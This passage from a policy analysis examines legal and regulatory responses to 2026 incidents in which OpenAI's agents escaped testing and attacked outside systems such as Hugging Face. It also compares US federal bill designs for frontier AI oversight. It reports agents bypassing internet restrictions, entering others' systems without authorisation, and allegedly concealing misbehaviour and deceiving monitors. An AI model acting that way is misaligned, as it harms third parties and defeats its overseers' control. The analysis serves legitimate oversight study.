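OpenAI also took the more costly step of pausing work on its models. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

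The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. Withholding a model nearly ready for sale is stronger evidence of changed conduct than a new policy document, because the company gives up revenue. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and what would end it, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether the additional safeguards were good enough.

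Anthropic's pause in general releases at the end of November is harder to attribute to the incidents, because by then the company had also met its own threshold for automated research.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and also promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The October report about disabled monitoring may be a sign that the new safeguards had gaps, or that OpenAI was now looking hard enough to find them.

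### California investigates

Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". A coalition of attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI demanding information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition thought the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

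At the end of September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Unlike the letter, which OpenAI could have ignored without breaking the law, the subpoena is legally binding. If a company withholds what a subpoena requires, the state can ask a court to order it to comply.

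Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that there were 80 comparable attacks. Still, after losing control dozens of times, OpenAI cannot easily describe one more failure as a freak event.

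### The lawsuit

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company. He also listed 100 unnamed defendants so that the state can add others later. The case is separate from the suits that eight states brought in October over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also objects that it allowed agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation. OpenAI's voluntary safety statements are therefore central to the case, although the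 state does not have to treat them as binding promises.

The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that such tests could do more harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users than good to society. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

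The state's argument is stronger on the failure to contain and monitor the agents than on the missing safeguards. Bonta criticises OpenAI for deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards when it trains and tests models, but evaluators sometimes need a version without them. Such a version requires a more secure test environment than a released product does.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI described it as unprecedented. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it unprecedented. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a developer can foresee a danger before it first occurs. Bonta notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it difficult for the company to argue that the general risk was a surprise. It would be harder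 for a court to decide whether OpenAI should have known that this particular test environment was weak.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major developers have found. It pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework. The complaint has some basis, since agents at other companies also reached outside systems. Four days earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had sued five developers, including OpenAI, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But if OpenAI told its customers that it closely controlled its tests when it did not, that statement would be false even if a competitor had the same failure.

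California is also asking a court to restrain an industry that supports the state's budget. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to go easy on developers, but the lawsuit is some evidence that Bonta's office has not.

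### What California could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its development and testing safe. He also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the maximum for the two named defendants would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The maximum would be much higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The profits are harder to estimate because a test brings in no money by itself. California would have to show that the tests or the misleading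 statements helped OpenAI earn specific profits from its products.

The court order could matter more than the money if it is specific. An order to "test safely" would leave OpenAI and the state arguing about what safe testing means. A judge could instead require the company to run its riskiest tests on computers with no internet connection, have staff review serious alerts within an hour, and report every escape to the state within three days. California could then return to court if OpenAI missed a requirement. These conditions are examples, and a judge would need expert evidence to choose real ones.

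No court had ruled on either claim when the state filed its case, and the suit was still open on 4 December.

### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The heading of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53, the state's AI law. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the state can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. However, press accounts of the suit describe allegations of deception, unauthorised access and public danger, and mention no claim that OpenAI violated SB 53.

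A private group had made that accusation two months earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations. At issue is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and which SB 53 requires it to follow. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four risks:

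- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The company was to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the necessary safeguards. It published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It said the newer document shows how its existing practices fit particular regulations.

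This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating in that category, "Critical", and so hardly concealed the danger. The company could make a similar argument about biological and chemical weapons, which the older framework also covers. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI would need to show it had assessed that risk in some other way. The older framework also omits manipulation, since OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

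It is also unclear whether OpenAI failed to assign the tiers or assigned them without publishing them. If it never assigned them, it broke a specific promise in its framework. If it did assign them, California would have to prove that OpenAI had also promised to publish them, or that its published summaries were inadequate. The state could find out whether the tiers were assigned by demanding the internal assessments.

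The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court found one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, but an official finding, unlike the Midas Project's accusation, would show other developers that they cannot publish one framework for the state and follow another.

The Midas Project could make its case without access to OpenAI's computers or staff, because the promise was precise enough to check against the documents that accompanied each model.

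SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Unless the attack injured someone, the state would probably have to rely on the incident category covering models that deceive their developers, which also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models concealed misbehaviour and tried to deceive monitors, which would meet part of that definition, but OpenAI could reply that nothing in the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

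### The European Union's requests and inquiry

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55. He says the office expected companies to have prepared their documents before enforcement began, and to have either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. The requests therefore look more like a general check on readiness than a response to the Hugging Face attack.

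Companies had to answer the AI Office's requests if the office sent them under Article 91 of the AI Act, as seems likely. That article requires a provider to supply the information that the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to do so. The title of each request, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt because in EU competition law a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Only a formal decision compels an answer under those rules. The AI Act does not make this distinction.

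The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels may be more useful for discovering incidents than information requests, because officials can request information only about problems they know to ask about.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

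Developers can argue that the EU AI Act does not cover incidents involving unreleased models, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model could do serious damage during a test without its developer breaking the Act, though other laws would still apply.

The Commission has at least two replies. According to CBS News, the July test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released to the public, so the exclusion may protect only one of them. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets that description once the agents reach other people's computers. OpenAI would probably answer that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that it had intended to keep its agents inside.

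The first reply is stronger because it does not require the Commission to treat an accident as a planned trial. It also has some support from the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and which requires them to manage risks during development as well as after release. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. If the Commission loses this argument, the EU's safety duties will largely not apply to unreleased models, at the stage when developers are most likely to have switched off their safeguards.

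Another difficulty is that the Commission gained its power to enforce these duties only after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for earlier conduct. A fine based on later incidents, or on a failure to fix known problems, would be harder to challenge.

### Federal and Australian inquiries

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it, though it may have given the investigators more to examine. The FTC can act against deceptive claims anywhere in the United States, so it could challenge the same sort of safety assurances as California could.

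In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Senators can question executives and publish what they learn, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests. They can also write laws, and Reuters reports that American legislators are considering a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

An Australian hearing concerns a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. A state court in San Francisco would have little reason to examine in detail what happened to Australian records, so an Australian inquiry could answer questions the lawsuit leaves open. Neither that inquiry nor the two in Washington is a finding that a developer broke the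 law.

### What changed the companies' behaviour?

OpenAI changed its plans without a court order. Its pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came before California's subpoena and lawsuit, so neither of those can have caused them. The prospect of legal action may have contributed, since state officials were already asking questions. The need to reassure customers, who had just learned that the company could not reliably control its own agents, may also have contributed. The public evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

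Legal pressure has had a clearer effect on what outsiders know. Hugging Face's warning, OpenAI's disclosures and the independent reports established most of the facts about the July attack. California's investigation added the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which the lawsuit made public. The state may learn much more if the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI could prevent that by settling early, unless the settlement required it to publish the evidence.

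As of 4 December, no fine or judgment against any developer over the incidents had been publicly reported. The consequences so far have been delays, legal expenses and damage to the companies' reputations. If California wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, a power that no state AI law currently gives anyone.

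## How should US federal law divide the work?

Members of Congress have proposed several laws for frontier developers that differ in which body would do each main task. Depending on the proposal, either a cabinet secretary or a federal judge could stop a dangerous model. The proposals also differ on whether California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their own statutes or federal law would displace them (preemption).

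### The fight over state laws

A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

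An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. Lawsuits may still have pressured states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

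In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A federal law therefore needs either Trump's consent or a good deal of Republican support.

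### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each large developer would write its own framework to meet them. Like California's law, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if training became more efficient.

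The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether its precautions were adequate. Firm B, the hypothetical developer that promised only "appropriate" testing, might pass the audit but still be found to have inadequate precautions.

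The second check applies only to developers that exceed both figures. A developer that had spent $15 billion and earned $2 billion would be exempt, however capable its models were.

The test of adequacy is also weaker than it sounds, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion of benefits and had a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so its precautions pass. A $5 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent another $100 billion of expected damage, but the test would not require it. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably expect the developer to have added it.

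The verification organisation would send its findings to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not withhold them. The company would have to explain how it planned to respond to any recommendations. The bill does not itself require the company to adopt them, although the Under Secretary could probably do so by regulation.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges.

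Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, almost a fifth of the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. No state AI law has a comparable penalty.

The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

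### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

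The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a judge would have to issue the order. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short. Requiring the government to convince someone outside the administration would help guard against orders meant to punish a company for political reasons. It is also a risk if the evidence is technical and incomplete, as early evidence of a model's escape probably would be.

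Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer this arrangement. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The administration lifted the controls around the beginning of July. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who wanted a model withdrawn on safety grounds would have to go to court. The FRONTIER Act also makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

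The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Anthropic would face fewer enforcers. It would also require competitors to follow many practices that Anthropic has already adopted. But binding all large developers is also the remedy for the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its pledge to pause. Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, would exempt smaller developers, which is hard to explain if the aim is to keep out new competitors.

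### Review before release

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits.

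That bill is easy to confuse with the Secure A.I. Development Act, or S. 5061, which Warner had introduced in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

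Republican senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, from September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of a testing programme. Developers would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the department could demand a model's code, training data and weights.

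A review gives officials time to examine a model, but they would need a licensing requirement to refuse it approval. An applicant for a licence would have to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power the government must show that a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that check developers and leaves developers free to release a model without approval.

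| Proposal | Who sets the requirements? | Who checks? | What could stop or deter a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimums; developers write frameworks | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, with developers writing safety plans | Registered private evaluators | Court order at Commerce's request |
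| Warner's S. 5061 | Congress | NSA | Daily fines for skipping review |
| Hawley's S. 2938 | Congress and the Energy Department | Energy Department | Daily fines for refusing to take part |

Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would impose a duty of care on developers, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

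### Ceiling or floor?

A federal law can set a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more than it does, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. Suppose Congress requires developers to be audited once a year, and a state requires an audit every six months by an auditor the state assigns. Under ceiling preemption, the state could not enforce its rule, and a developer would need only the yearly audit. Under floor preemption, the developer would also have to follow the state's rule, though a well-designed state audit could satisfy both laws. A state rule requiring an audit only every two years would make no difference in either case, because the developer would still need the yearly federal audit.

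The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would probably preempt Illinois's audit duty, though Illinois could argue that a duty already in its law is not "new". California might also lose part of its ban on misleading statements, because that ban covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, while the federal one covers only knowing falsehoods in reports on new models. California could probably continue its case against OpenAI, because the case relies on general state laws, which the Act would leave in place.

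State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law. But if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have displaced state laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed. He said on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. The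 July text has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

Trahan changed course on 19 November, publishing an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

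When federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. If a state required audits every three months but let developers' own staff do them, its rule would be stricter than the federal one on timing but laxer on independence. Congress could avoid this problem by telling courts to compare each requirement separately. Developers would then need an independent audit every three months.

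Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states and argues that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses. His argument is fair for AI laws in general but weak for frontier safety, because the heaviest state duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million of revenue, and New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, not just those on frontier safety. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

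For now, a federal floor that states can exceed seems better than a ceiling. States wrote the only American statutes on frontier safety, and a ceiling would fix the rules at whatever Congress could agree on in one year. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if states began to impose incompatible duties. Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts can already set aside a state rule that directly conflicts with a federal one.

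### The case for industry self-regulation

The White House comes closest to this position. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" in September and dismissed developers' requests for regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His administration prefers the voluntary White House Accord. It also warns that a "patchwork" of state laws would undermine American innovation, as Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reports.

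The argument has two good premises. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and they can change a safeguard in a day, while a regulation can take a year. The argument also depends on a third premise, that developers will use this knowledge to protect the public even when it costs them money. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack are some evidence for this, but OpenAI had failed to notice the attack, and the record of Responsible Care in the chemical industry also counts against it.

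The administration has not relied on developers' judgement alone, and it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July it was considering an independent body to vet models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, so the new body would be a public-private hybrid.

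Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell states to do the same, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If the administration is confident in self-regulation, it could let some states pass safety laws and compare the results with those in states that don't, though the comparison would be hard because the same few companies operate in both.

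### The case for co-regulation

Obernolte and Trahan want private experts to do the technical work and the government to set minimum rules and impose sanctions. Anthropic's draft has the same basic design. OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements in September, after its agents had attacked outside systems. It also supported California's bill on AI auditors, but too late to have much effect on the outcome. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its support at about the time the governor's office said he had signed the bill.

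Safety organisations accept much of this design, but not a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, acting on the view that companies' assurances need a public enforcer.

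Co-regulation depends on private checkers being skilled and independent. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and bar developers from making payment depend on the result. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its clients' models proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. These rules are stronger than the Accord's, but each developer would still choose and pay its own checker, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform there. Congress could avoid this by having the Under Secretary assign and pay the verifiers.

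The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. This may persuade more organisations to take on dangerous work. But a merely careless verifier would have little to fear from victims, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent against carelessness.

Public sanction also has to be credible. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to use the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary alone. The president can fire the Secretary at will, and the current president does not believe in the danger the power is meant to address. A law could let the Under Secretary or a state attorney general ask a court for an order if the Secretary refused to act.

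### The case for direct state control

Warner and Hawley would have government agencies themselves examine models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and plan a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Some business leaders also support strong public powers. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

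Their best argument is that private incentives fail when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth, and that a fine imposed after the harm may come too late to help the victims. Both premises seem right. They justify giving the government the power to stop a model, but they do not show that officials should do all the testing.

The state needs expertise to test models, and its expertise varies by subject. The NSA is well placed to judge a model's hacking ability but has no obvious advantage on biological weapons. Twenty-one days is short for a full evaluation. Collecting the weights of every leading model would create a valuable target for thieves.

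Timing is a more serious weakness of Warner's July bill. The bill requires developers to hand over a model before release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype. A review just before release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders also cover internal use.

Officials may also use their powers erratically. In August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators criticised the administration's "unpredictable" oversight of frontier models and its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their criticism is hard to reconcile with giving the same administration more power, unless the law also specifies what officials should look for and requires them to give written reasons.

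Under the most defensible division, private specialists would do most of the testing, because they have the skills, but a public body would assign them. The federal government would write minimum rules, which states could exceed, and could stop a model at any stage, subject to review by a judge within days. For the few most capable models, a government testing institute would repeat some of the tests before the developer used the models widely, even inside the company. Developers would have to give up more control over their testers than Anthropic or OpenAI has offered to, and the institute would need many more specialists.

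*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session. If it passes, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably override its main duties, while Trahan's outline would preserve any that were stricter than the federal rules.
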